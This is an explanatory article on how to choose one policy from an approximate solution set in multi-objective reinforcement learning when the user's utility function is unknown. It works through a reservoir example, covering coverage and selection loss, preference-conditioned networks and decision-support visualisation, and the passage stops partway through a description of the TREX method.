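# Choosing a policy from an approximate solution set in multi-objective reinforcement learning when the user's utility function is unknown

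## Multi-objective problems, utility functions and solution sets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with tasks that have several objectives. The agent receives a separate reward for each objective after each action, and the best policy depends on how the user trades the objectives off against each other. The user is the person or group whose preferences should determine the choice of policy, such as a patient or a government.

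Often nobody can state those preferences before training starts. Many algorithms therefore return a set of policies, each with a different trade-off between the objectives, so that any plausible user can find a good one. Only one policy can run at a time, so someone still has to choose, and that requires information about the user that isn't needed to compute the set.

### A reservoir as a decision problem

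Water reservoirs are one of the field's standard examples. Farmers downstream need water in the irrigation season, so the dam's operator stores it through winter and spring. People on the lake shore want the level to stay within a safe range. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that storing more water for a dry summer raises the risk of floods, and that hydropower and navigation complicate the trade-off further.

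The reservoir model in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation Supplementary Material* (2014) puts the two main objectives into formulas. If $h$ is the water level after a release and $\varrho$ is the amount released, the rewards are

$$r_1 = -\max(h - 50,\, 0), \qquad r_2 = -\max(50 - \varrho,\, 0).$$

The reward vector has two components, both written as negative numbers. The first is the flooding, measured as the water level above a threshold of 50, and the second is the shortfall between the release and a water demand of 50. For example, a level of 53 and a release of 46 give (−3, −4).

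*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models a much larger case, the Nile basin. Its agent sets the releases from four dams every month for 20 years, a total of 240 decisions. The four objectives are to minimise Egypt's irrigation deficit, minimise Sudan's irrigation deficit, keep the water behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam high enough to generate power, and maximise hydropower from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia disagree about the Renaissance Dam, so they have no agreed ranking of the objectives.

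The usual formal model for such tasks is the multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP), a tuple $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle$. For the reservoir, $S$ is the set of possible water levels and $A$ the set of possible releases. $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, which accounts for uncertain rainfall, and $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbf{R}$ returns the reward vector, with one entry for each of $d \geq 2$ objectives. An ordinary Markov decision process is the same except that its reward is a single number.

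If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector that follows the agent's $t$-th action, the value vector of a policy $\pi$ is its expected total reward in each objective, with later rewards discounted:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots\big].$$

When a policy's value is a vector with one entry per objective, one policy can do better than another on irrigation and worse on floods, and the vectors alone do not determine which is better overall. With a single objective, each value would be one number, so two policies would either be equally good or one would be better.

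Engineers commonly avoid this by combining all the objectives into a single reward from the start. They might set a large penalty for a flood, a bonus for power and a smaller penalty for each month of unmet demand, then train the agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the numbers until the result seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this is a semi-blind search, which can stop arbitrarily far from the best policy because the engineer tries only a few of the possible combinations. It also lets whoever tunes the reward make a decision that belongs to someone else, such as a government. They cite two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, a device that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the objectives, and some gave better policies than the first study found.

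Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward can express everything people mean by goals. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) argues that this assumes someone can choose a function that turns value vectors into single numbers, then build a single-objective problem whose summed rewards match those numbers. The first step isn't possible while the function is unknown.

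### Four policies and two ways to rank them

Suppose a reservoir has only four possible operating policies: A (10, 1), B (8, 5), C (5.5, 6.4) and D (2, 9). The first number in each value vector measures irrigation supply, and the second measures flood protection. Higher is better for both.

Some comparisons need no knowledge of the user. A policy $\pi$ Pareto-dominates a policy $\pi'$ if it is at least as good in every objective and strictly better in at least one:

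$$V_i^{\pi} \geq V_i^{\pi'} \ \text{ for every objective } i, \quad \text{and} \quad V_j^{\pi} > V_j^{\pi'} \ \text{ for some objective } j.$$

A fifth policy worth (7, 4) would drop out at once, because B gives more of both. The Pareto front is what remains after removing every dominated policy:

$$PF = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{no other policy in } \Pi \text{ Pareto-dominates } \pi\},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all policies on offer. A, B, C and D are all on the front, since each step from A towards D gains flood protection and gives up irrigation.

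Going further takes a utility function (or scalarisation function) $u: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$, which turns a vector of objective values into one number expressing how much the user likes it. The simplest form is linear, a weighted sum:

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi},$$

with non-negative weights that sum to 1. This form fits well when the objectives have market prices. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the value vector counts the expected kilos of each and the weights are the day's prices.

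The four-policy example needs only one weight, $w$ on irrigation, because flood protection gets $1 - w$. The utilities are then $1 + 9w$ for A, $5 + 3w$ for B, $6.4 - 0.9w$ for C and $9 - 7w$ for D.

| Policy | Value vector | Best weighted sum when $w$ is | Worse of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | above 2/3 | 1 |
| B | (8, 5) | between 0.4 and 2/3 | 5 |
| C | (5.5, 6.4) | never | 5.5 |
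| D | (2, 9) | below 0.4 | 2 |

Policies B and D tie at 6.2 when $w = 0.4$, and policies A and B tie at 7 when $w = 2/3$. C comes closest to the best score at $w = 0.4$, where it scores 6.04. No weights make C the best policy, because its value vector lies slightly below the straight line between B and D.

Yet a user could reasonably prefer C. If they judge a policy by the lower of its two values, so that $u(\mathbf{V}) = \min(V_1, V_2)$, C is the best of the four, as the last column shows. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner in the same position, who prefers a site with a modest amount of two minerals to richer sites with only one, because the mixed site partly satisfies clients with different interests. If no weighted sum selects that site, the owner's utility function must be non-linear, whether or not the owner realises it.

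When the utility function $u$ is non-linear, it also matters whether it is applied before or after averaging over runs. Scalarised expected returns (SER) applies $u$ to the average outcome over many runs, $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}^{\pi}])$, where $\mathbf{G}^{\pi}$ is the total reward vector of one run. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates SER with a company that processes large numbers of videos every day. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies $u$ to each run's outcome before averaging, $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G}^{\pi})]$, which suits a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The two criteria agree whenever $u$ is linear. The four-policy example uses SER.

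### What a solution set promises

A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every utility function in some class $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\forall u \in \mathcal{U}\ \ \exists\, \pi \in CS\ \ \forall \pi' \in \Pi:\quad u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \geq u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}).$$

By the usual definition, a coverage set also contains only policies that are best for at least one function in the class of utility functions. The class is easy to overlook in Hayes and colleagues' general formula, which has only "for every $u$" and leaves the class to the surrounding text. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) include it explicitly in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where a coverage set has an optimal policy for each member of a given set of utility functions.

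A solution set's guarantee of optimality is meaningful only for a stated class of utility functions. Under the constant function $u(\mathbf{V}) = 0$, an example from Roijers and colleagues, every policy has the same utility and is therefore optimal, so requiring a policy to be "optimal for some utility function" rules out nothing. Requiring the set to contain an optimal policy for every possible function doesn't narrow it either. For any value vector, there is a function that gives it 1 and every other vector 0, so the set would need a policy for every value vector that any policy can reach. As Roijers and colleagues note, an algorithm that assumes nothing about the utility function cannot discard any policies.

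The weakest assumption in common use is that more of an objective never lowers utility. A function is monotonically increasing if $V_i \geq V'_i$ for all $i$ implies $u(\mathbf{V}) \geq u(\mathbf{V}')$. It is strictly increasing if a gain in one objective with no loss elsewhere also always raises utility. Under a strictly increasing function a dominated policy can never be best, which justifies the Pareto front. The weaker-side function $\min(V_1, V_2)$ is increasing but not strictly so, since raising C's flood protection from 6.4 to 7 leaves its utility at 5.5. Under such a function a dominated policy can tie for best but can never beat the whole front, so the front is still enough for these users. The exception is a problem with no best policy. Rodriguez-Soto (2026) proves in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that this can happen even with finitely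 many states and actions and a strictly increasing function.

Several policies on the front may have the same value vector. Keeping one policy for each vector gives a Pareto coverage set, which serves the same users with fewer policies.

A stronger assumption buys a smaller set. If the user's function is linear, a convex coverage set is enough:

$$\forall \mathbf{w}\ \ \exists\, \pi \in CCS\ \ \forall \pi' \in \Pi:\quad \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \geq \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}.$$

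In the running example, the Pareto front is {A, B, C, D} and the convex coverage set is {A, B, D}. An algorithm designed for users with linear utility functions would correctly discard C. The user who cares about the weaker side would then never see C and would have to settle for B, with a utility of 5 instead of 5.5.

Exact solution sets can be very large, and many of their policies may differ negligibly. Algorithms for realistic problems usually aim for an approximate solution set, which should contain a nearly optimal policy for each utility function in the class.

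### Which set a problem calls for

Early work tended to define the solution as the Pareto front. Roijers and colleagues argue that the solution should instead be derived from the user's needs. Before any policy is run, someone has to judge how good each value vector is overall, even if only in their head. The contents of the solution set then depend on what is known about that judgement, which policies the user will accept, and whether one policy or several are needed. Their taxonomy combines these factors, and Hayes and colleagues later extended it to more scenarios.

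| Utility function | One policy needed, no randomising | One policy needed, randomising allowed | Several needed, no randomising | Several needed, randomising allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One stationary policy | One stationary policy | Convex coverage set of stationary policies | Convex coverage set of stationary policies |
| Monotonically increasing | One non-stationary policy | One random mixture of stationary policies | Pareto coverage set of non-stationary policies | Convex coverage set of stationary policies |

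A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a non-stationary one can also depend on the time or past rewards. With one objective the distinction hardly matters, because some stationary policy is always optimal. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example by White to show that this changes with several objectives. The example has one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action yields (10, 10). Alternating between the first two yields about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives, but a deterministic stationary policy cannot alternate because the state never changes.

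The bottom-right cell is surprising because the smaller convex coverage set is enough for all monotonically increasing utility functions, including non-linear ones, if the user accepts randomisation and cares about average outcomes. In the running example, an operator who draws lots once at the start, running B with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4, gets an expected value vector of (5.6, 6.6), which dominates C. C is therefore worth keeping only if such lotteries are ruled out.

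There are often good reasons to exclude random mixtures of policies. A patient may object to having their medicine chosen by a coin toss, and Hayes and colleagues warn against any reservoir policy with some chance of opening the gates and flooding the town below, however good its other outcomes. The running example does not allow mixtures.

### Planning, selection and execution

Roijers and colleagues divide the process into three phases. In the planning or learning phase, an algorithm computes the solution set. In the selection phase, a person or a program picks one policy from it. In the execution phase, that policy runs.

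Hayes and colleagues worked through the planning phase for a single dam with a flooding objective and a water-demand objective, assuming only that the user's utility function was monotonically increasing. Their algorithm trained for 30 rounds of 50 policies each, using a score that favoured undominated and varied results. In the last round, 11 policies were undominated and 48 of the 50 came reasonably close to the front. They also ran a single-objective version 30 times, with randomly drawn weights each time. Although the weights were spread evenly over the whole range, most of these runs ended up near the same point, about −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for unmet demand.

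How the selection phase goes depends on what becomes of the utility function. Hayes and colleagues list six scenarios, of which four need only a line each:

- **Known utility function:** the user's function is available before learning, so the algorithm looks for one policy and there is no selection phase.
- **Interactive decision support:** the agent learns about the user's preferences while it learns about the environment.
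- **Dynamic utility function:** preferences shift over time, as when a new government takes over a military purchasing plan, and the system switches to another policy.
- **Review and adjust:** the user picks a policy, reviews it and may then change the pick or even the list of objectives.

The remaining two matter most when a finished set is waiting and the utility function is missing. In the unknown utility function scenario, the function comes to light after planning and before execution. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that must balance travel delays against pollution, where the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price changes daily. Replanning the whole system every morning would take too long, so the operator computes a coverage set in advance. Once the day's price is in, selection is a calculation:

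$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in CS} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}).$$

In the decision support scenario, the users look at the policies and choose one, and their utility function is never made explicit. Suppose a new train line would speed up the transport system but spoil a beautiful view. Nobody may be able to put a number on the view, especially in a committee whose members disagree. Roijers and colleagues see an advantage in choosing this way because, as they note from decision analysis, people find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs.

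An algorithm can produce the same set in both scenarios. The transport operator then only needs to plug in a price, while users in the decision support scenario have to compare the policies themselves. On the Nile problem, where each policy has four values to weigh, the three general-purpose algorithms that Osika and colleagues tested returned 9, 41 and 51 policies on average, and a specialised water-management method returned 327.

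## Why a complete solution set leaves the choice open

Suppose Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia received a perfect coverage set for the Nile. Each country could be sure that the set contained an optimal policy for it, but it wouldn't know which policy that was. A coverage set contains an optimal policy for every utility function, but that policy can differ from one function to another. If a single policy were optimal for all of them, the objectives would hardly conflict.

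The set is also the same for every user. In the reservoir example, suppose one user cares only about flood protection ($w = 0$) and another only about irrigation ($w = 1$). Both receive the convex coverage set {A, B, D}, so a fixed rule based only on the set has to pick the same policy for both, even though D is best for the first user and A is best for the second. The compromise, B, would give the first user 4 units less utility than D and the second user 2 units less than A.

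### Coverage loss and selection loss

Let $S$ be the solution set, $\hat{\pi}$ the policy that someone picks from it, and $u$ the user's utility function. If a best policy exists, the user's total loss splits into two parts:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) - u(\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\pi}}) = \underbrace{\max_{\pi \in \Pi} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) - \max_{\pi \in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})}_{\text{coverage loss}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi \in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) - u(\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\pi}})}_{\text{selection loss}}$$

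The best utility in $S$ cancels when the two parts are added, so they sum exactly to the total loss. Neither part can be negative. An approximation guarantee bounds only the coverage loss, which doesn't depend on $\hat{\pi}$.

Suppose an algorithm for the reservoir finds only A and D, and the operator runs A.

| Weight on irrigation, $w$ | Best of all four policies | Best of {A, D} | Coverage loss | Selection loss from running A |
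|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, 9 | D, 9 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.45 | B, 6.35 | D, 5.85 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | B, 6.5 | A or D, 5.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | A, 10 | A, 10 | 0 | 0 |

For users with linear utility functions, the coverage loss of {A, D} is at most 1.0, at $w = 0.5$, so the set is a decent approximation by that measure. The user with $w = 0$ has no coverage loss but still loses 8 in utility if the operator runs A.

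Adding B to the set would bring the coverage loss to zero for all linear users, but the user with $w = 0$ would still lose 8 under A. In general, adding policies never reduces the most a user can lose by choosing badly from the set, because the gap between the user's best and worst options can only widen or stay the same.

The limit of 1.0 also depends on the class of utility functions. The user who judges a policy by the lower of its two values gets 5.5 from C and at most 2 from {A, D}, so the coverage loss is 3.5.

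### Errors in the value vectors

So far the value vectors have been exact, but reinforcement learning algorithms usually only estimate them. The estimation errors add to the selection loss even when users know their utility function perfectly.

A utility function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if changing every objective by at most $\delta$ changes the utility by at most $L\delta$. Weighted sums and the lower-of-two-values function both have $L = 1$. Suppose each estimate $\tilde{\mathbf{V}}$ is off by at most $d$ in any objective. Let $\pi_S$ be the user's true best policy in the set and $\hat{\pi}$ the one that looks best on the estimates. Then

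$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\hat{\pi}}) \geq u(\tilde{\mathbf{V}}^{\hat{\pi}}) - Ld \geq u(\tilde{\mathbf{V}}^{\pi_S}) - Ld \geq u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi_S}) - 2Ld.$$

The first and last steps each allow for one estimation error, and the middle step holds because $\hat{\pi}$ has the highest estimated utility. The user therefore loses at most $2Ld$ in utility from estimation error. The loss can reach this bound. For example, with $w = 0.5$ and errors of 0.5, B could appear as (7.5, 4.5) and A as (10.5, 1.5). Both would then appear to be worth 6, and a user who chose A would lose 1.0.

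The bound doesn't help users with hard thresholds, because their utility functions jump at the threshold and so have no finite $L$. For example, if a town rejects any policy with flood protection below 5, B just passes, and a tiny error could rule it out.

Hayes and colleagues warn that neural networks can add noise and systematic bias to the estimates. They recommend taking the policies out of the learning algorithm and evaluating each thoroughly in separate runs before choosing one.

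### What an approximation guarantee covers

For every value vector on the true Pareto front, an approximate front with tolerance $\tau$ contains one that differs from it by at most $\tau$ in each objective. If the user's utility function has Lipschitz constant $L$, the coverage loss is at most $L\tau$.

Hayes and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, the additive $\varepsilon$-indicator, which counts only shortfalls. For {A, D} it equals 4, because A falls 4 short of B on flood protection and D falls even further short of B on irrigation. The coverage loss is therefore at most 4 for every increasing utility function with $L = 1$. The actual loss was at most 1.0 for users with linear utility functions, and it was 3.5 for the user who judges a policy by its lower value.

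*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm with a guarantee of this kind. The algorithm starts with a box that must contain the whole front. In each round, it chooses a point in the box and uses a single-objective solver to search for a policy that beats this point in every objective.

- **If the solver finds one**, the algorithm adds it to the set. It can then discard everything the new policy dominates, and also everything better than the new policy in all objectives, since no policy can achieve that.
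- **If the solver fails**, the region above the point contains nothing that would improve the set by more than the tolerance, so the algorithm discards that region.

The algorithm stops once no undiscovered policy can be more than $\tau$ away from the set. It takes at most $\prod_j k_j - \prod_j (k_j - 1)$ rounds, where $k_j$ is the range of objective $j$ divided by $\tau$, rounded up. Both reservoir objectives range over 8 units, so with $\tau = 1$ the algorithm takes at most 15 rounds. With four such objectives, the limit would be 1,695. The procedure assumes only that users prefer more of each objective to less.

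For linear utility functions, *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) defines an $\varepsilon$-convex coverage set as one whose coverage loss is at most $\varepsilon$ for any weights. The set {A, D} qualifies with $\varepsilon = 1$. Such a set always contains a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any given weights, but someone has to supply the weights to identify that policy.

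### How researchers score solution sets

Researchers compare algorithms by scoring the sets they produce. The most common score is hypervolume, the volume of the region that the set's value vectors jointly dominate, bounded by a chosen reference point. With two objectives, this volume is an area.

Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, argued for scores based on the user's utility and proposed two. Expected utility averages the utility of the best policy in the set over a probability distribution $P_u$ of utility functions:

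$$\text{EUM}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P_u}\Big[\max_{\pi \in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\Big].$$

Maximum utility loss is the largest coverage loss that any user in the class could suffer:

$$\text{MUL}(S) = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \Big(\max_{\pi \in \Pi} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) - \max_{\pi \in S} u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi})\Big).$$

The full set of optimal policies is rarely available in practice, so Hayes and colleagues suggest using a good reference set, such as all the policies found by the algorithms being compared.

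The table below shows these scores for the reservoir, assuming linear utility functions with every $w$ equally likely. The last column gives the average utility of a policy drawn at random from the set.

| Set | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (2, 1) | Expected utility | Maximum utility loss | Average utility of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, D} | 26 | 0 | 7.50 | 1.0 | 5.50 |
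| {A, B, D} | 50 | 24 | 7.63 | 0 | 5.83 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 54.9 | 28.9 | 7.63 | 0 | 5.86 |

Hypervolume is hard to interpret. Moving the reference point to (2, 1), the lowest value of each objective on the front, reduces the hypervolume of {A, D} from 26 to 0. Adding C raises the hypervolume by 4.9, although no user with a linear utility function would choose C. Hayes and colleagues raise the same objection and recommend the utility-based scores.

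But those scores don't measure selection either. Both formulas contain $\max_{\pi \in S}$, which assumes that each user gets their best policy in the set. Adding B to {A, D} raises expected utility by 0.13, while the gap between perfect and random picking from {A, B, D} is 1.8, more than ten times as much. None of the three scores measures that gap.

### Policies that take weights as input

Many recent algorithms train a single neural network instead of a list of policies. This network, called a preference-conditioned policy, takes weights on the objectives as an extra input and is meant to act as the best policy for those weights. During training, the algorithm typically draws new weights for each episode and uses them to calculate the reward. Afterwards, the user can enter any weights without retraining the network.

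Choosing a policy then becomes choosing weights. Suppose a perfect network controls the reservoir and the user's true weight on irrigation is 0.3. If they enter 0.39, the network still runs D and they lose nothing. If they enter 0.45, it runs B and they lose 1.0. If they enter 1, it runs A and they lose 3.2.

Users also need to know what the weights mean. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use a non-linear function called smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation:

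$$u(\mathbf{V}, \mathbf{w}) = -\kappa \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i (I_i - V_i)}{\kappa}\right).$$

Here $I_i$ is a value that objective $i$ cannot exceed, and $\kappa$ controls the smoothing. When $\kappa$ is close to zero, the function depends almost entirely on the largest weighted shortfall from these ideal values. For the reservoir, with ideal values of (10, 9) and a weight of 0.45 on irrigation, this rule selects C, whereas a weighted sum with the same weights selects B.

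Kubo and colleagues prove that, with positive weights and policies that may randomise, each choice of weights leads to exactly one Pareto-optimal value vector. As long as no weight gets too close to zero, a small error in the weights changes that vector only slightly. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the authors offer no such theory for their neural-network version, which achieved the best average hypervolume rank on eight benchmark tasks. That version gets its coverage by sweeping through the possible weights, and the user still has to choose one combination.

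A network can also respond badly to the weights it receives. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can score well on the standard measures while ignoring the preference weights. A reservoir network with the connection reversed would run A when irrigation has the lower weight and D when irrigation has the higher one. Its set of policies would still be {A, D}, with the same hypervolume and an expected utility of 7.50, but users who enter their true weights would get an average utility of only 3.50.

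To detect this, de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose checking, for each objective, whether higher weights go with higher returns, using a rank correlation. Another remedy is to drop the maximum from the expected utility formula. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, computes

$$\text{EU} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}\big],$$

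where $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the policy that the network actually runs for weights $\mathbf{w}$. The reversed network would score 3.50 on this version. It is a better test of the network, but it still takes for granted that the user enters the right weights.

### When a network loses part of its coverage

A preference-conditioned policy accepts any weights, even those for which it performs poorly. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) found in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a common training shortcut can cause this poor performance.

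Hindsight relabelling is a shortcut that comes from tasks with a goal. If a robot misses its target, the algorithm can store the attempt as a successful example of reaching the place where it ended up. The multi-objective version replaces the weights the agent was given with weights that match the trade-off it achieved. This makes less sense, because a hopping robot asked to balance speed against energy use may fall over after a few steps, and the algorithm then treats those steps as what the user wanted.

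Bonin and colleagues compared training with and without relabelling for four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. This gave 36 settings, usually with 16 random seeds per setting. They measured expected utility using the version without the maximum. Relabelling reduced expected utility in 19 settings, by up to four standard deviations, improved it in one, and made no clear difference in the other 16.

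They also used two measures of coverage. Effective coverage counts how many distinct trade-offs the network offers. If $\rho_k$ is the share of possible weights for which the $k$-th value vector is best, then

$$C = \exp\Big(-\sum_k \rho_k \ln \rho_k\Big).$$

Abandoned preference mass (APM) is the share of possible weights for which the best available utility is less than 90% of the utility available from the network trained without relabelling. For the reservoir, {A, B, D} has an effective coverage of 2.96. If training collapsed onto D alone, effective coverage would fall to 1 and APM would be 54%.

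Across the 32 settings with usable results, relabelling lowered mean effective coverage from 2.6 to 1.9. In the settings where relabelling did harm, APM averaged 69%. APM correlated more strongly with the effect of relabelling (−0.73) than effective coverage did (+0.40). In one hopping task, the network kept a varied set of trade-offs but got worse at all of them, so APM reached 100% while effective coverage did not reflect the problem. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge that APM and expected utility come from the same results, so APM's correlation doesn't independently explain the harm.

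Their experiments on the cause are more informative. In one hopping task, relabelling up to half of the stored steps did no harm, but relabelling all of them lowered expected utility by about 3.5 standard deviations. A simple fix also worked well. Instead of replacing the requested weights, it mixed them with the achieved ones:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{used}} = 0.75\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{requested}} + 0.25\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{achieved}}.$$

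This brought 16 of the 19 harmed settings back to normal and cut their average APM from 69% to 6%, but it made one previously unaffected setting worse. All the tasks were simulations with two or three objectives, so the results may not hold for larger problems.

This kind of collapse is a loss of coverage that is hard for a user to notice, because the network still accepts their weights and runs a policy. Even a perfect method for finding the right weights can't recover a policy that the network never learned.

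### Is selection the easy part?

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* that researchers put great effort into producing solution sets but left the selection phase "under-studied". They argued that selection is part of solving the problem, since a poor choice can undo the benefit of a good set, and tested ways to learn a user's preferences by asking questions.

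Roijers and colleagues took the opposing view that a set with an optimal policy for every possible weight setting solves the multi-objective problem. They called scalarisation "trivial" in the unknown utility function scenario, where the weights become known before anyone has to select a policy. In *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) likewise note that a weight vector directly guides the choice when the agent runs, provided that the user's utility function is known in advance and can be written as a formula.

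Under that condition the defence is right, as in the transport example. Selection is also fairly easy if the set is small enough for a person to look through, as Hayes and colleagues point out. The complaint applies when the set is large and nobody can state the utility function. It still applies to much of the field's evaluation practice, since de las Heras Molins and colleagues found that most work on adapting to preferences reports only measures of the set, such as hypervolume.

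Even a known utility function settles the choice only if the value vectors include everything the user cares about. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a submarine hunts for treasure, with treasure and time as the two objectives. Some policies with nearly equal value vectors send the submarine in opposite directions. If the waters to the left were off limits but no objective reflected this, the utility function could rank a forbidden route highest. Their software flags pairs of policies with similar values but very different behaviour, and a person then judges whether the difference matters.

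## Leaving the choice to a person who inspects the set

The most direct way to choose a policy is to show the user the solution set and let them pick one, without anyone having to write down a utility function.

### The case for inspection

Users may have no settled preferences until they see the options. In *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, a survey of decision-support methods, Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues (2023) cite research suggesting that preferences depend on context and that people often work them out only when they have to choose. Cibulski (2024), who worked closely with decision-makers, also describes preferences as forming step by step during the choice in *Visual Analysis for Multi Attribute Choice*. If so, any weights a water minister names before seeing the policies may be little more than guesses.

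Inspection also puts no limits on the form of the utility function. An operator who cares about the weaker of the two values can choose C if it is in the set.

The decision also stays with the people accountable for it, such as a committee or a city council. A single optimised solution comes with one combined score, which would not show Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia who gains and who loses. With a set of solutions, they can negotiate over the irrigation deficits themselves.

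Inspecting the set is difficult because of the amount of information. According to Osika and colleagues' 2023 survey, a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions, and comparing solutions can be overwhelming even with three or four objectives. Most of the tools below are meant to reduce what the user has to take in.

### Charts of the whole set

A single scatter plot shows the entire front when there are two objectives. For more than two, a common choice is the parallel coordinate plot, which has one vertical axis per objective and one line per policy. Policy B would be a line from 8 on the irrigation axis to 5 on the flood-protection axis. Lines that cross show a trade-off, as when A starts above D and ends below it.

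These plots get crowded quickly. The survey's plot for a simplified Nile problem already looks cluttered with four objectives. Highlighting the best policy for each objective helps, but those extreme policies may not suit any user. Each pair of objectives can instead have its own scatter plot, which takes 6 plots for four objectives and 45 for ten, but the user then has to follow the same policy from plot to plot. Some tools compress the policies' values into two or three dimensions, but this usually distorts the distances between policies.

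Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) compared four common chart types in *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*. The survey reports that they studied how the charts affected the speed and accuracy of people's decisions, and found a "ceiling" on the number of dimensions a person can consider at once. This ceiling limits how much a better chart can help.

A chart can also influence the choice through the attraction effect, a tendency to favour an option when a similar but clearly worse one appears beside it. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* reports three crowdsourced experiments. Two gave good evidence for the effect in scatter plots, and one was inconclusive. In the reservoir example, showing the dominated policy worth (7, 4) might make B more popular, although B would be no better. Removing dominated policies before showing the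 set eliminates such decoys.

*From Information to Choice* (Oral et al., 2023) surveyed 88 visualisation tools for decision-making. It found that users often had little flexibility to manipulate what they saw, and noted a lack of tools that accept or elicit preferences.

### Grouping policies by values and behaviour

A tool can also sort the policies into groups, so that the user compares a few groups first. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, group policies both by their value vectors and by how they behave. Their method has four steps:

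1. **Score the states.** The method runs each policy 50 times and scores every state it visits by how much the choice of action matters there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. If the best release from a nearly full reservoir leads to a return of 9 and the worst to a return of 1, that state scores 8.

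2. **Summarise the policy.** The five highest-scoring states represent the policy's behaviour. An existing technique called Highlights finds these states and produces short videos of what happens around them.
3. **Measure distances.** Each pair of policies gets one distance between their value vectors and another between their five-state summaries.
4. **Search for groupings.** An evolutionary algorithm looks for groups that are compact and well separated on both distances. A grouping that is good on one may be poor on the other, so the algorithm returns several compromises.

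Osika and colleagues examined in detail a simulated highway task with 12 policies that traded off speed, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. All 12 avoided collisions well, so only speed and keeping to the right were left to compare. Grouping the policies by value gave very different results from grouping them by behaviour, and the agreement score was mostly close to zero, the level expected by chance. For example, three fast policies had similar values, but the videos showed that two of them overtook flexibly while the third stayed far behind the car ahead.

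One suggestion for users without a technical background is to show them only one typical policy from each group. This makes the choice easier but can bring back some coverage loss, because the user's best policy may be one of those left out.

### Explaining how a policy makes its trade-off

Once a user has narrowed the choice to a few policies, they may want to know why each one performs as it does. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, trace a policy's trade-off back to particular movements. They use trajectories, which are recordings of the states, actions and rewards in a run. For a given set of weights, their method works as follows:

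1. It records 25 runs of the policy.
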